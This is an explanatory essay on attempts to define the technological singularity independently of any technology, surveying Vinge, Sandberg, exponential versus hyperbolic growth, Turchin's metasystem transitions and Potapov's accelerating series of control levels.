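# Defining the technological singularity without reference to any particular technology

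## What people have meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which accelerating change ends the pattern of history so far. Writers borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, and since the 1950s they have applied it to different events: the creation of a machine smarter than any person, the moment when nobody can foresee the future, and the moment when technological progress is fastest. It now nearly always refers to artificial intelligence (AI). Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reported that Silicon Valley's leaders believe the world has reached a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. A few authors have tried to define the singularity without naming AI or any other technology.

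### From von Neumann to Vinge

The idea that history is accelerating is older than the word "singularity". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts that Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, extrapolating from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. The word came later, in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam gave the matter one sentence and did not say what the singularity would consist of or what would cause it. The passage does not mention computers, although von Neumann had done early work on electronic computing.

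The statistician I. J. Good proposed a cause in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a passage Vinge (1993) later quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

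Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, combined Good's argument with von Neumann's word. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) traces the present usage to a 1983 piece in which Vinge compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. His fuller statement, a 1993 essay for a NASA symposium, lists four ways in which technology might produce greater than human intelligence. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, the connection between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

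Vinge had already moved some way from tying the singularity to one technology, since he thought any of four could produce it. But he still required superhuman intelligence, which he called the essence of the singularity. He read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress, which alone would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Vinge also described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he reported that science fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future. These two descriptions need not refer to the same event, because superhuman minds might be fairly predictable, and a large war could make the future unpredictable without them.

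### Nine meanings

Later writers pulled the word further apart. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature:

- Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of still better technology.
- Intelligence explosion: smarter systems make themselves smarter in a strong feedback loop.
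- Emergence of superintelligence: an intelligence far above the human level comes into being.
- Prediction horizon: people can no longer foresee the future from what they know now.
- Phase transition: life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, such as a new level of control over systems that used to run separately.
- Complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises both the payoffs and the instability, until a crisis forces a different dynamic.
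- Inflection point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where it stops speeding up and starts slowing down.
- Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time.

Sandberg added that few people, if any, find the last of these plausible. The best-known sense is probably accelerating change, because of the futurist Ray Kurzweil and his chart of evolutionary milestones. Fortune (2026) credits his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* with helping to make the word popular. People who agree on a meaning can still disagree on scale. Sandberg distinguishes a local singularity, in which one small group or system pulls ahead, from a global one, in which the whole economy advances together. In a talk, Vinge (2005) allowed for anything from a transition of less than 100 hours to one that lasts years and whose beginning and end are debatable.

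Some meanings of "singularity" describe things that can occur independently, such as superintelligence and acceleration. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, a 2025 paper, is therefore too generous in treating many definitions as compatible descriptions of similar phenomena. Sandberg imagines human intelligence staying constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level. Observers notice little for a long time, then the machines pass through the narrow human range and keep improving. Superintelligence emerges without any acceleration. Vinge's glut of riches is the reverse case, with acceleration but no superintelligence.

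Some of the meanings conflict. Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist of AI risk, sorted singularity talk into three schools (accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion) and found that their modest claims support each other but their strong claims do not. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips, to 2099. That forecast is worthless if nobody can predict what superhuman minds will do, and it is wrong if those minds speed up research, because the curve should then bend sharply upwards.

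Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, still looked for a common core, and proposed that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The superintelligence may be artificial or belong to enhanced human beings, so this definition does not require machines. It does not cover Sandberg's whole list, though, because neither an inflection point nor a complexity disaster requires anyone to be cleverer than people are today.

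### Neutral and objective definitions

A definition is technology-neutral if it names no machine or invention, so that any technology could satisfy it. It is objective if applying it does not depend on what observers know, expect or value. People easily mistake a technology-neutral definition for an objective one because it sounds more scientific, but neutrality does not by itself make a definition good.

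The prediction horizon does not refer to any particular technology, but it is not objective, because it depends on what somebody can foresee. Suppose one forecaster can see ten years ahead with some confidence and another can see thirty. They would put the horizon at different dates in the same world, and a better forecasting method would move it even if nothing else changed. The horizon also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue, pointing out that a person would have to play at its level to know where it would move. But a spectator who cannot guess a single move may still safely bet on Deep Blue to win.

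Von Neumann's remark has the same weakness in the words "as we know them". Potapov (2018), in *Technological Singularity*, observes that many human affairs are already quite different from those of 200 years ago, so by this standard the singularity may have happened. The standard for what counts as human also changes, and Potapov wonders whether a genetically modified person, or even a person with a computer, would still meet it.

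The definition "a digital computer passes test X" is objective because, once someone has specified the test, anyone can check the result, whatever they expected or hoped. But it applies only to digital computers, so it would exclude the same abilities if they arose in enhanced brains or in a network of people and tools. Good's definition is similar in that it compares abilities rather than expectations, although "far surpass" needs a test before anyone can apply it.

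The popular usage that Kahn describes has neither property. It names AI, and whether people can "keep up" depends on which people and what they are trying to follow. The event horizon, currently the favourite metaphor, hides a similar difficulty. Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." A black hole's event horizon is a boundary that nobody outside can see past and from which nothing returns. Altman can hardly have meant the limit on sight, because the same post forecasts what AI will contribute. Klainerman reads the phrase as a point of no return, the arrival of a system capable of autonomous self-improvement. He doubts that AI has reached it, because improving particular components under human direction is a different achievement. Whether such a system has arrived is a question about the world, while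 whether the future has become unforeseeable depends partly on who is trying to foresee it.

Potapov wanted both properties, and defined the singularity as the point where an accelerating series of new levels of control stops following its past pattern. Sandberg's inflection point can also have both, because once people have agreed what to plot, whether the curve has such a point doesn't depend on the observer. Yudkowsky objected to the inflection point by asking what makes it an interesting moment in history, apart from its definition. His objection applies to any event defined purely by the shape of a curve, since such an event may be real but unimportant. Anyone who offers such a definition, including Potapov, needs a separate argument about what follows from the event.

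### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

If the singularity is the end of a pattern, its meaning depends on what the pattern was. Discussions of it often involve two kinds of growth, and people casually call both exponential.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 10 years reaches 2 after 10 years, 4 after 20 and about 1,000 after a century. It becomes very large but never infinite. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes 10 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times add up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.

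| Year | Doubling every 10 years | Doubling times of 10, 5, 2.5 … years | 1 divided by the hyperbolic quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 18.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 0.0625 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite | 0 |

The hyperbolic column follows the formula A = 20 / (20 − t), where t is the year. The singularity date, written t*, is the year in which the denominator reaches zero. The last column shows how to recognise such a curve in data. Francis Heylighen explains in *The Socio-technological Singularity* (Principia Cybernetica Web) that the inverse of a hyperbolic quantity falls in a straight line, which reaches zero at the singularity date.

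*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes both kinds of growth with one equation, in which the speed of growth equals kAʳ, where A is the present size and k and r are constants. If r is 1, doubling the size doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, doubling the size more than doubles the speed, and the curve has a singularity date. In the example above, r is 2, so doubling the size makes growth four times as fast.

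Ord retells a toy model by Ray Solomonoff from 1985 that shows why doubling times could shrink. In the model, AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and they run on those computers. If the first doubling of speed takes them 2 years, they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. The model gives infinite speed after 4 years.

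Doubling times can shrink forever, however, without producing a singularity date. Suppose the first doubling takes 10 years and the nth takes 10/n years, giving 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½, 2 and so on. This sequence begins just like the hyperbolic one, but its sum has no upper limit, and a thousand doublings take about 75 years. Ord calls attention to this middle ground, where growth outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite at any date, and notes that Kurzweil thought it more plausible than hyperbolic growth. Evidence that growth is speeding up is therefore not by itself evidence for a singularity date.

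The choice of curve matters for dating the singularity. A hyperbola becomes infinite at a specific time, which can serve as the date. An exponential curve, like the one in the example that doubles every decade, has no such point, so the date must come from outside the curve, for instance from a threshold that somebody picks.

### Why an infinity marks the failure of a model

Nothing becomes infinite on that date. In year 30 the formula above gives a value of minus 2, which no population or stock of inventions can have, so by then the equation no longer describes anything real. Some factor that the equation left out, too small to notice at the start, must have become dominant before year 20.

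In Solomonoff's model, the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half and the twentieth takes two minutes, so somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in two minutes. Ord proves that growth in such steps can become infinite only if the time for each trip round the feedback loop falls towards zero quickly enough. Any minimum time, however short, rules out infinite growth, although growth may still be faster than exponential. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result with a fixed delay between an improvement and its use.

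Limits on the quantity itself have the same effect. World population long followed a roughly hyperbolic curve, but it could never have followed that curve to infinity. Its growth has slowed, and Heylighen calls the slowdown itself a revolutionary event because it broke a trend that had lasted through all of human history.

Some economists discard any model that produces an infinity. Sandberg thinks this is a mistake, because a model can describe present growth well and fail later. He cites Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who say such singularities are "not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Vinge took a similar view in his 2005 talk, describing a singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

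If the fit is sound, the pattern must break before the singularity date. It may break long before, and the equation can't be used to predict whether levelling off, collapse or some new kind of growth comes next. It also doesn't determine how much will have changed by the time the pattern breaks. The quantity in the table grows fourfold if the hyperbola holds until year 15, but more than a thousandfold if it holds until a week before year 20.

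## How a new level of control arises

Potapov's definition of the singularity depends on a way of recognising new levels of control that comes from Valentin Turchin, a Soviet computer scientist. Turchin called the arrival of such a level a metasystem transition. Turchin (1977) used the idea in *The Phenomenon of Science* to describe evolution from the first living cells to modern science and industry. The book belongs to cybernetics, the study of control and organisation in all kinds of objects.

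### Copies under a common controller

A new level of control arises when a process copies a system S, such as a living cell, possibly with variations, and the copies become parts of a larger system, S′. This larger system also contains a mechanism that controls the copies' behaviour and production. Control here means selecting among another system's possible states or actions. Turchin and Cliff Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica's *The Metasystem Transition*, call S′ a metasystem with respect to S, and call its creation the metasystem transition. Since S′ is itself a system, the process can repeat, and each repetition adds a level.

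Every transition has a scope, which is the original system S, and a scale, which is the number of such systems that come together. When 10,000 conscripts form an army, the scope is the individual conscript, not the society the conscripts come from, and the scale is 10,000. The smallest scale is one, because a controller can arise over a single system that has no copies.

Modified copies of S often make up the controller. *Integration and differentiation* (Turchin, 1991) gives the examples of the nervous system, which consists of specialised cells, and of officers, who are soldiers with special training and functions. The other parts usually specialise too. A muscle cell contracts well but can no longer live alone, as its single-celled ancestors did.

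So far this describes a transition by its structure, that is, by its parts and how they fit together. Turchin also described transitions by function, meaning what the system does. If A is the activity at the top level of control, the new level has an activity of its own, A′, which consists in controlling A:

control of A = A′

Turchin and Joslyn value this formula because it lets an observer identify a transition without knowing the exact structure of the system.

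### From movement to culture

Turchin, in *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, a chapter of the 1977 book, applied the formula to the evolution of animals, beginning with the parts of a single cell. A later chapter continues the sequence to human society. It contains six transitions:

| Transition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Control of position = movement | The parts of a cell lie where chance puts them | Structures such as cilia and flagella set them in motion |
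| Control of movement = irritability | Movement has no connection with the surroundings | An outside stimulus sets off or changes the movement |
| Control of irritability = complex reflex | A stimulus produces its response directly | A network of nerves comes between them, and the response also depends on a goal |
| Control of reflexes = associating | Inborn connections stay the same for life | Experience forms new connections and removes old ones |
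| Control of associating = thinking | An animal associates only what its experience presents together | A person can associate any two things |
| Control of thinking = culture | Each individual has only its own model of the world | People use language to build and correct a shared one |

In each row, something previously fixed by outside conditions becomes variable, so trial and error can work on it. The fourth and fifth rows show the difference this makes. If a whistle always accompanies a dog's food, the dog comes to salivate at the whistle alone, but its environment determined what it would learn. Turchin contrasts this with a person who needs to drive in a nail, has no hammer and picks up a bronze bust of Napoleon, even though nothing in that person's experience had connected busts with nails.

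Turchin calls this ability imagination. Suppose that situation A can lead to situation D, D to I, and I to the goal Z. An animal may know all three steps and still be unable to get from A to Z, because it has no association between A and Z. A person can try out sequences of steps mentally, discard those that lead nowhere, and arrive at A → D → I → Z.

The last transition depends on language, which Turchin regarded as an extension of the brain. Most people can keep track without counting if three enemies enter a cave and two leave, but if 25 enter and 13 leave, they need fingers, pebbles or numerals. These aids form a model of the world that is outside any one person's head, so other people can use, check and extend it.

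Turchin presented his account of thinking as a hypothesis because so little was known about the brain's structure, and he did not claim that the boundaries were sharp. Apes, for example, stack boxes to reach food, so they have some imagination. The human transition came when control of associating crossed a threshold and began to matter for survival.

### The multicellular organism

Turchin and Joslyn call the multicellular organism the classic example of a metasystem transition. S is a cell that can survive on its own, and S′ is an organism that may contain millions of such cells. At first the control only holds the cells together, and no separate part of the organism is in charge of it. Later the cells specialise and form tissues, the tissues form organs, and hormones and nerves control the whole organism.

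Few lineages have completed this path. *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995) quotes the biologist Leo Buss, who examined 23 groups of protists, which are mostly single-celled organisms. Seventeen of these have multicellular members, but only three, which gave rise to plants, fungi and animals, have specialised cells in more than a handful of species.

The obstacle is competition between the parts. A cell that puts its resources into dividing leaves more descendants than a cell that works for the body, while the body still protects it. Such free riders spread, and cooperation breaks down. The parts therefore need some control that stops them from evolving separately. The cells of a body have the same genes, which reduces the competition but does not end it. Neighbouring cells also stimulate and inhibit each other's growth, and natural selection among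 whole organisms maintains these controls.

Heylighen and Campbell find different solutions in ant and human societies. Ant workers are sterile, so a worker that rebels cannot pass on its rebelliousness. People reproduce independently, and Heylighen and Campbell suggest that culture takes the place of shared genes. If learners tend to adopt the majority's beliefs, each group becomes uniform while the groups remain different from each other. Groups whose beliefs encourage cooperation can then displace the rest. But people within each group still compete, so human societies remain less integrated than a body or an ant colony.

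Some transitions do not fit the definition, which requires copies of S. Sharov (1998) points out in *Metasystem Transitions in Biology* that a metasystem can also arise through symbiosis, when dissimilar, previously independent systems join. A lichen, for instance, combines an alga with a fungus.

The multicellular organism fits the definition but not the formula. Turchin wrote that its emergence "is not describable in functional terms", because the functional account is the same whether parts of an organism multiply and combine or whole organisms do. Irritability, for example, already exists in single cells. Turchin's main sequence therefore leaves out the multicellular organism, although it is the classic example of a metasystem transition.

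### Why the controlled parts multiply

Once a controller exists, having more of what it controls is an advantage. Turchin called this the law of branching growth of the penultimate level, where the penultimate level is the one directly below the new controller.

The law rests on the argument that blind trial and error can find a working arrangement of a few parts but not of many. If each part can take 10 positions, three parts have 1,000 possible arrangements, while 20 parts have 100 billion billion. A new controller is therefore likely to arise over a small group. Additional parts are of little use until the controller exists to coordinate them. As they are added, the larger and more varied collection makes it worthwhile to improve the controller. *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level* (Turchin, Heylighen and Joslyn, Principia Cybernetica) describes this as positive feedback, in which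 a small initial change accelerates strongly, then slows as the system reaches a new equilibrium.

The genetic code is one example. Once sequences of four kinds of nucleotide could specify proteins, the sequences grew to many thousands of nucleotides. Turchin explains the size of the human cerebral cortex in the same way. The cortex stores associations, and a large store became valuable once the brain could form associations at will.

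According to the law, the controller comes first and the mass multiplication second, an order that evidence could contradict. Turchin's cases illustrate this order but do not test it, because he selected them with the theory already in mind. The feedback can also stall. In 14 of Buss's 17 multicellular groups, at most a handful of species evolved specialised cells.

If the law is right, a transition has at least two possible dates, one for the first rudimentary controller and another for the rapid growth that follows. Turchin held that a transition appears in a functional description only at the later stage, after the penultimate level has branched out. These dates can be far apart. In *From Step to Step*, Turchin treats the making of new materials as a transition in human production. It began with leather tanning and pottery, but its advantages became indisputable only with metals, especially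 iron.

### Transitions as phases of faster change

Heylighen restated the theory in 1995 in terms of variety and constraint. Variety is the number of distinct possibilities, and a constraint is whatever reduces it. Joslyn (1995), in *Semantic Control Systems*, gives an example in which one part of a system has three possible states and another has two, making six combinations. If the relation between the parts allows only three of these, the constraint has removed the other three. Similarly, a board and a rock can lie in countless positions relative to each other, but they form a lever only when the rock supports the board.

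Heylighen defined a system as a constraint on variety, and a metasystem as a constrained variation of constrained variety. Learning is an example of a metasystem. An animal with only inborn reflexes shows a few of the many possible pairings of stimulus and response, so its reflexes are a constraint. In an animal that learns, the pairings change, so the constraint itself varies. Experience constrains this variation by limiting which new pairings form.

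Heylighen defines control as a constraint that a separate system exerts. This is stricter than Turchin and Joslyn's usage. Cells that merely stick together constrain one another, but no separate system constrains them, so by Heylighen's definition they are not yet under control.

The restatement also changes what a transition is. Variety and constraint each make more of the other useful, and this feedback drives branching growth. Heylighen concluded that transitions are phases of accelerated change in a continuous evolution towards more variety. If so, a transition has no exact starting point, and somebody has to decide how much faster change must become before it counts as a transition.

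### The problem of counting levels

Turchin and Joslyn believe that the metasystem transition provides "a kind of objective quantitative measure of evolution" and distinguishes progress from regress. Their case is strongest where the formula applies. To establish that an animal controls its reflexes, an observer needs to know how its behaviour changes with experience, but not what its nerves are made of. Loren Graham noted in the foreword to Turchin's book that the principles of organisation matter to Turchin and the substance does not. A singularity defined by such transitions can therefore be technology-neutral. However, an objective measure should also lead people who know the same facts to count the same number of transitions, and this one has not.

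Turchin's main sequence has one level above individual thinking, namely culture. Last (2015), in *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, finds three transitions in the human past. Each combined a new source of energy with a new medium of information:

- Hunting and spoken language supported bands and tribes, typically of 100 to 250 people. Groups of great apes have at most about 50 members.
- Agriculture and writing supported chiefdoms and kingdoms, from a few thousand people to empires of as many as 100 million.
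- Fossil fuels and the printing press supported nation-states, the largest of which have more than a billion people.

Turchin also found transitions within culture, but different ones. The first was the composite tool, such as a spear with a stone point, which joins two things that people had used separately. Farming brought plants and animals under human control. Metalworking produced materials that nature had not supplied, engines replaced muscle power, and automation then controlled the engines. In the book's last chapter, Turchin added critical thinking and science as further levels that arise within culture.

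Heylighen's 1995 list has eleven transitions and includes physical processes that came before life. It also includes sexual reproduction, which Turchin's sequence leaves out. Principia Cybernetica explains that the metasystem in this case is the species, because a sexual organism's offspring always differ from it genetically and only the species as a whole maintains a more or less stable gene pool.

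Turchin partly answered the problem by arguing that transitions differ in importance according to where they happen. A transition in the highest controlling part of an organism affects everything it does, while one "in the provinces", several levels down, may improve the whole only slightly. An analyst could then count transitions at the top and ignore the others. But Turchin did not follow this rule consistently. He accepted that an ant colony is a metasystem made of whole organisms, yet denied that it is a new stage in evolution. He called it "a blind alley" on the grounds that ants cooperate only in basic functions and create no new models of reality. The definition of a metasystem does not require new models of reality, so the main sequence depends on a judgement about which new activities matter.

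Such judgements can decide whether history appears to accelerate. Potapov's pattern requires the intervals between transitions to shrink, and Turchin's dates for the transitions in production make it possible to check. Composite tools appeared about 40,000 years ago, farming about 7,000 years ago, bronze in the fourth millennium BC, engines in the eighteenth century and automation in the 1950s. The outcome depends on which metal marks the start of metalworking:

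| Interval | If metalworking starts with bronze | If it starts with iron (1300 BC) |
|---|---|---|
| Composite tools to farming | 33,000 years | 33,000 years |
| Farming to metalworking | 1,000 to 2,000 years | 3,700 years |
| Metalworking to engines | about 5,000 years | about 3,000 years |
| Engines to automation | about 200 years | about 200 years |

Every interval is shorter than the one before if we choose iron, but the pattern fails if we choose bronze, because the third interval is then much longer than the second. Turchin had a reason to emphasise iron, but someone who preferred to use a technology's first appearance would choose bronze.

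### Whether societies are control systems

All these counts assume that human societies contain levels of control. Heylighen and Campbell see two difficulties with this assumption. The first is deciding where a social system ends, since a group of friends, for example, has no boundary comparable to a cell's membrane. They ask whether an employee still belongs to the firm while watching television at home, and whether a child joins society at birth or only after years of upbringing.

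The second difficulty is establishing that the system controls anything. William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, required a control system to have a goal, a sensor, a device that compares the sensor's reading with the goal, and a means of acting on the difference. A thermostat has all of these. Powers argued that a society does not, because only individuals have goals and perceptions. He accepted that people influence each other, but placed the highest level of control inside each person. By this standard, none of Last's transitions produces a new level of control, and neither does Turchin's step from thinking to culture.

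Heylighen and Campbell take a position between Turchin's and Powers's. They define social control as any constraint that makes individuals act more for the benefit of their social system than they otherwise would. Laws, markets, neighbours who watch each other and a person's own conscience can all do this. This broad definition fits ordinary experience better than Powers's, but it makes control a matter of degree, so it doesn't give a whole number of levels unless somebody adds a threshold. Applying it also requires estimating how people would have behaved without the constraint.

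| Account | Levels above individual thinking |
|---|---|
| Turchin's main sequence | One (culture) |
| Last | Three (bands and tribes, chiefdoms and kingdoms, nation-states) |
| Turchin's history of production | Five within culture (composite tools, farming, metalworking, engines, automation) |
| Powers | None |

People can disagree about where a system's boundaries lie and still study it objectively. Joslyn describes two traditions in systems theory, one that treats systems as real objects with real relations between their parts, and another that treats them as distinctions that an observer draws. Joslyn wants to combine the two, as the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby did. An observer chooses the boundary, but what happens inside it does not depend on the observer. By the same reasoning, analysts could agree in advance on the scope of the transitions they will count and on how much control is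 enough. Their count would then be objective in the same sense as a census that uses an agreed definition of a household.

Turchin and Joslyn do not give rules for counting levels, so their claim to an objective measure is premature. Even an agreed count would only rank systems, and would not show that a system with six levels is twice as complex as one with three. Several authors have proposed separate measures of complexity.

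### Sandberg's objection

Sandberg doubts that the concept is precise enough to use for counting, arguing that the transition is undefined without a detailed model of how the subsystems behave. This is a serious objection, because a biologist can't say when the cluster of cells becomes a controlled body without knowing how the cells affect one another's growth.

The best reply to Sandberg is that a functional description can define a transition without such a model. Pavlov could compare dogs' responses before and after training and establish that they had learned, without a theory of how neurons store an association. To apply the same test to another activity A, an observer shows that A used to follow a fixed rule and that something in the system now changes the rule selectively. This answers Sandberg for most of the sequence from movement to thinking. It doesn't help with the multicellular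 organism, for which Turchin offered no functional formula, and it helps little with societies, where people disagree about whether anything above the individual does the selecting.

The reply also does not address prediction. Potapov concedes in *Technological Singularity* that the theory is not detailed enough to describe the "hardware" of a metasystem. It does not explain, for example, how nervous systems arose as a new basis for control alongside DNA. Sandberg allows that past transitions provide analogies for future ones, and suggests studying whether similar circumstances lead to similar forms of organisation. Buss's figures suggest a mixed answer, since many lineages became multicellular but few developed specialised cells.

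*models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) reports that metasystem transitions are usually treated qualitatively, but mentions at least one mathematical model in which they lead to an infinity at a finite date. Turchin's theory itself has no timeline, as Potapov acknowledges, so anyone who wants to show that the transitions are accelerating must get the dates from another source.

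## The singularity as an accelerating series of control levels

Alexey Potapov, an AI researcher, added a timeline to Turchin's theory, which lacks one. An older suggestion had already linked the theory to the singularity, on the grounds that a single metasystem transition contains the kind of acceleration people associate with the singularity.

### Acceleration within one transition

Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn noted in *The Future of Humanity*, a Principia Cybernetica Web page they began in 1992 and revised in 1999, that technological innovation and scientific knowledge grow at least exponentially and perhaps hyperbolically. Neither kind of growth can continue in the same form, so they expected "some radical change of process". Turchin's law of branching growth, which describes the feedback between a controller and its multiplying parts, offered a candidate for this change. They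 thought human thinking might now be undergoing this kind of explosive growth, with a superhuman "global brain" emerging above it.

This acceleration occurs within a single transition, and in Principia Cybernetica's account of the law it is temporary. The law does not require the intervals between transitions to get shorter. If a transition came every million years, each could have its own burst of growth, and there would still be no singularity date.

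Heylighen came closer to the stronger claim in a 1997 page on the Principia Cybernetica Web. He wrote that scientific discovery doubled about every 15 years, and that the doubling time was shrinking because people were communicating and processing new knowledge more efficiently. He also anticipated two of Potapov's positions: that knowledge and intelligence might reach values that are infinite "for all practical purposes", and that it makes little sense to debate whether the singularity will come in 2029 or 2035.

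### Potapov's two regularities

Potapov took the missing timeline from Ray Kurzweil, who had collected 15 lists of key events in evolution and history. Their compilers chose different events, but in each list the gaps between events shrink towards the present. In *Technological Singularity*, Potapov inferred that the transitions of universal evolution follow two regularities:

- Between transitions, systems with a given level of control grow exponentially in capacity or complexity.
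- From one transition to the next, the waiting time shrinks geometrically and the growth rate rises geometrically.

A geometric change multiplies a quantity by the same factor each time. Potapov defines the singularity as the point at which these patterns end.

The definition does not name a particular technology, and Potapov discusses several that could speed up their own development and so lead to the next transition. Genetic engineering might produce cleverer people who then improve genetic engineering, nanorobots might enhance human brains, and an AI might improve its own design and hardware. Potapov expects the technology with the shortest doubling time to reach the transition first. This counts against genetic engineering, because each new generation takes years to be born and educated.

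### From shrinking waits to a finite date

Exponential growth alone does not produce a singularity date, as Potapov acknowledges. The date comes from the shrinking waits. Suppose the next transition is T years away, and each later wait is r times as long as the one before it, where r is between 0 and 1. The total time for all the transitions is

S = T + rT + r²T + r³T + …

Multiplying both sides by r gives

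rS = rT + r²T + r³T + …

This is the same series without its first term. Subtracting it from the first line leaves S − rS = T, and therefore

S = T / (1 − r)

If T is 50 years and r is 1/2, the waits are 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 years and so on. They add up to 100 years, so infinitely many transitions fit into that time.

The result depends heavily on r. With the same first wait of 50 years, an r of 0.6 gives 125 years and an r of 0.9 gives 500. If r is 1, the waits stay the same, so there is no date.

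The method is easy to misuse because two intervals are enough to calculate a date. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber (2006) imagined a historian in 1525 looking back at three recent breakthroughs. Printing began in the West around 1444, Europeans reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed after another 24. If the intervals keep halving, the remaining ones (12, 6, 3 years and so on) add up to 24 years, so history converges around 1540. Schmidhuber suspected that people and history books give recent events more space than distant ones, so the events that seem important will always seem to be speeding up.

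Real forecasts have used the same arithmetic. Sandberg reproduces a formula by Gerald Hawkins for the dates of "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thinking. Each interval between mindsteps is a quarter of the previous one, and the dates converge on 2053, but Hawkins had only five data points.

### Whether complexity becomes infinite too

Potapov wrote that the simplest extrapolation takes complexity to infinity in a finite time. Shorter intervals between control levels do not imply this on their own, because each level lasts for less time than the one before and so contributes less growth, unless the growth rate rises fast enough to compensate.

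The table continues the example with a first wait of 50 years and r = 1/2. Complexity doubles every 5 years at the first level. The growth rate doubles at each transition in one version and rises by half in the other.

| Level | Lasts (years) | Ends in year | Total doublings if the growth rate doubles each time | Total doublings if the growth rate rises by half each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
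| 2 | 25 | 75 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 30 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 93.8 | 40 | 27.3 |
| 5 | 3.13 | 96.9 | 50 | 30.5 |
| All levels | 100 in total | 100 | Infinite | 40 |

In the last column, complexity grows about a trillionfold by year 100 but remains finite. If the growth rate rises by a factor g at each transition, the number of doublings per level changes by a factor of r × g. Complexity becomes infinite only if r × g is at least 1. In that case the whole curve is hyperbolic, even though each piece is exponential. Potapov does not give a value for either factor, so the two regularities as stated are compatible with both columns.

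Economic history may come close to the condition for infinity. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models world product, the value of everything people produce, over the past two million years. Its best model has three exponential modes. World product doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. It doubled about nine times under hunting, about eight times under farming and at least nine times under industry. The number of doublings per mode stayed roughly constant, while growth became more than a hundred times faster with each new mode.

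Hanson's model also supports the claim that growth is exponential between transitions. Its average error was 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best single hyperbola. But it has more adjustable parameters than a hyperbola, which usually improves a fit. The series is also short, with only three modes. These are modes of economic growth, and nobody has shown that each corresponds to a new level of control.

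### Why the waits might shrink

Potapov found the shrinking intervals between events in the lists of events and did not derive them from Turchin's theory. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024) proposes a mechanism that could produce them, in which existing things combine to form new ones. Counting each element by itself as a combination, three elements form seven combinations, four form 15, and five form 31. The model gives larger combinations less weight because they are harder to achieve.

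Each new milestone therefore multiplies the rate of further milestones by a constant factor. Bellina and colleagues estimated this factor as 1.67 for one list of milestones and 1.84 for another. Each wait between milestones would then be about 60 or 54 per cent as long as the previous one, which is the geometric shrinking that Potapov described.

This makes the pattern less mysterious, but it is weak evidence that combining earlier milestones caused it. Bellina and colleagues knew of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, so they assumed that any combination of earlier ones might matter. They also found that the number of milestones becomes infinite because the model treats time as continuous. If the same model advances in fixed steps, the number grows explosively but remains finite after any number of steps.

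Each step in Solomonoff's model takes some minimum time, which rules out an infinity, and the same limit applies to levels of control. A new controller has to form and take control of existing systems, so the waits in the example would stop shrinking before year 100.

### The "True" and the "Essential" singularity

In *Technological Singularity*, Potapov calls the imaginary point of infinite complexity the "True Singularity" and puts it no more than a few decades away if past trends continue. But nothing can be truly infinite according to current science, so Potapov expects growth to follow an S-shaped curve and slow as it approaches some limit. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, an article about what might follow such a slowdown, also describes a hyperbolic trend that is not expected to last.

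Potapov cares about how complex control systems become before growth slows. If the inflection point is still a few decades away, there will be enough growth for an "Essential Singularity", after which the most advanced control systems will become far more complex than today's.

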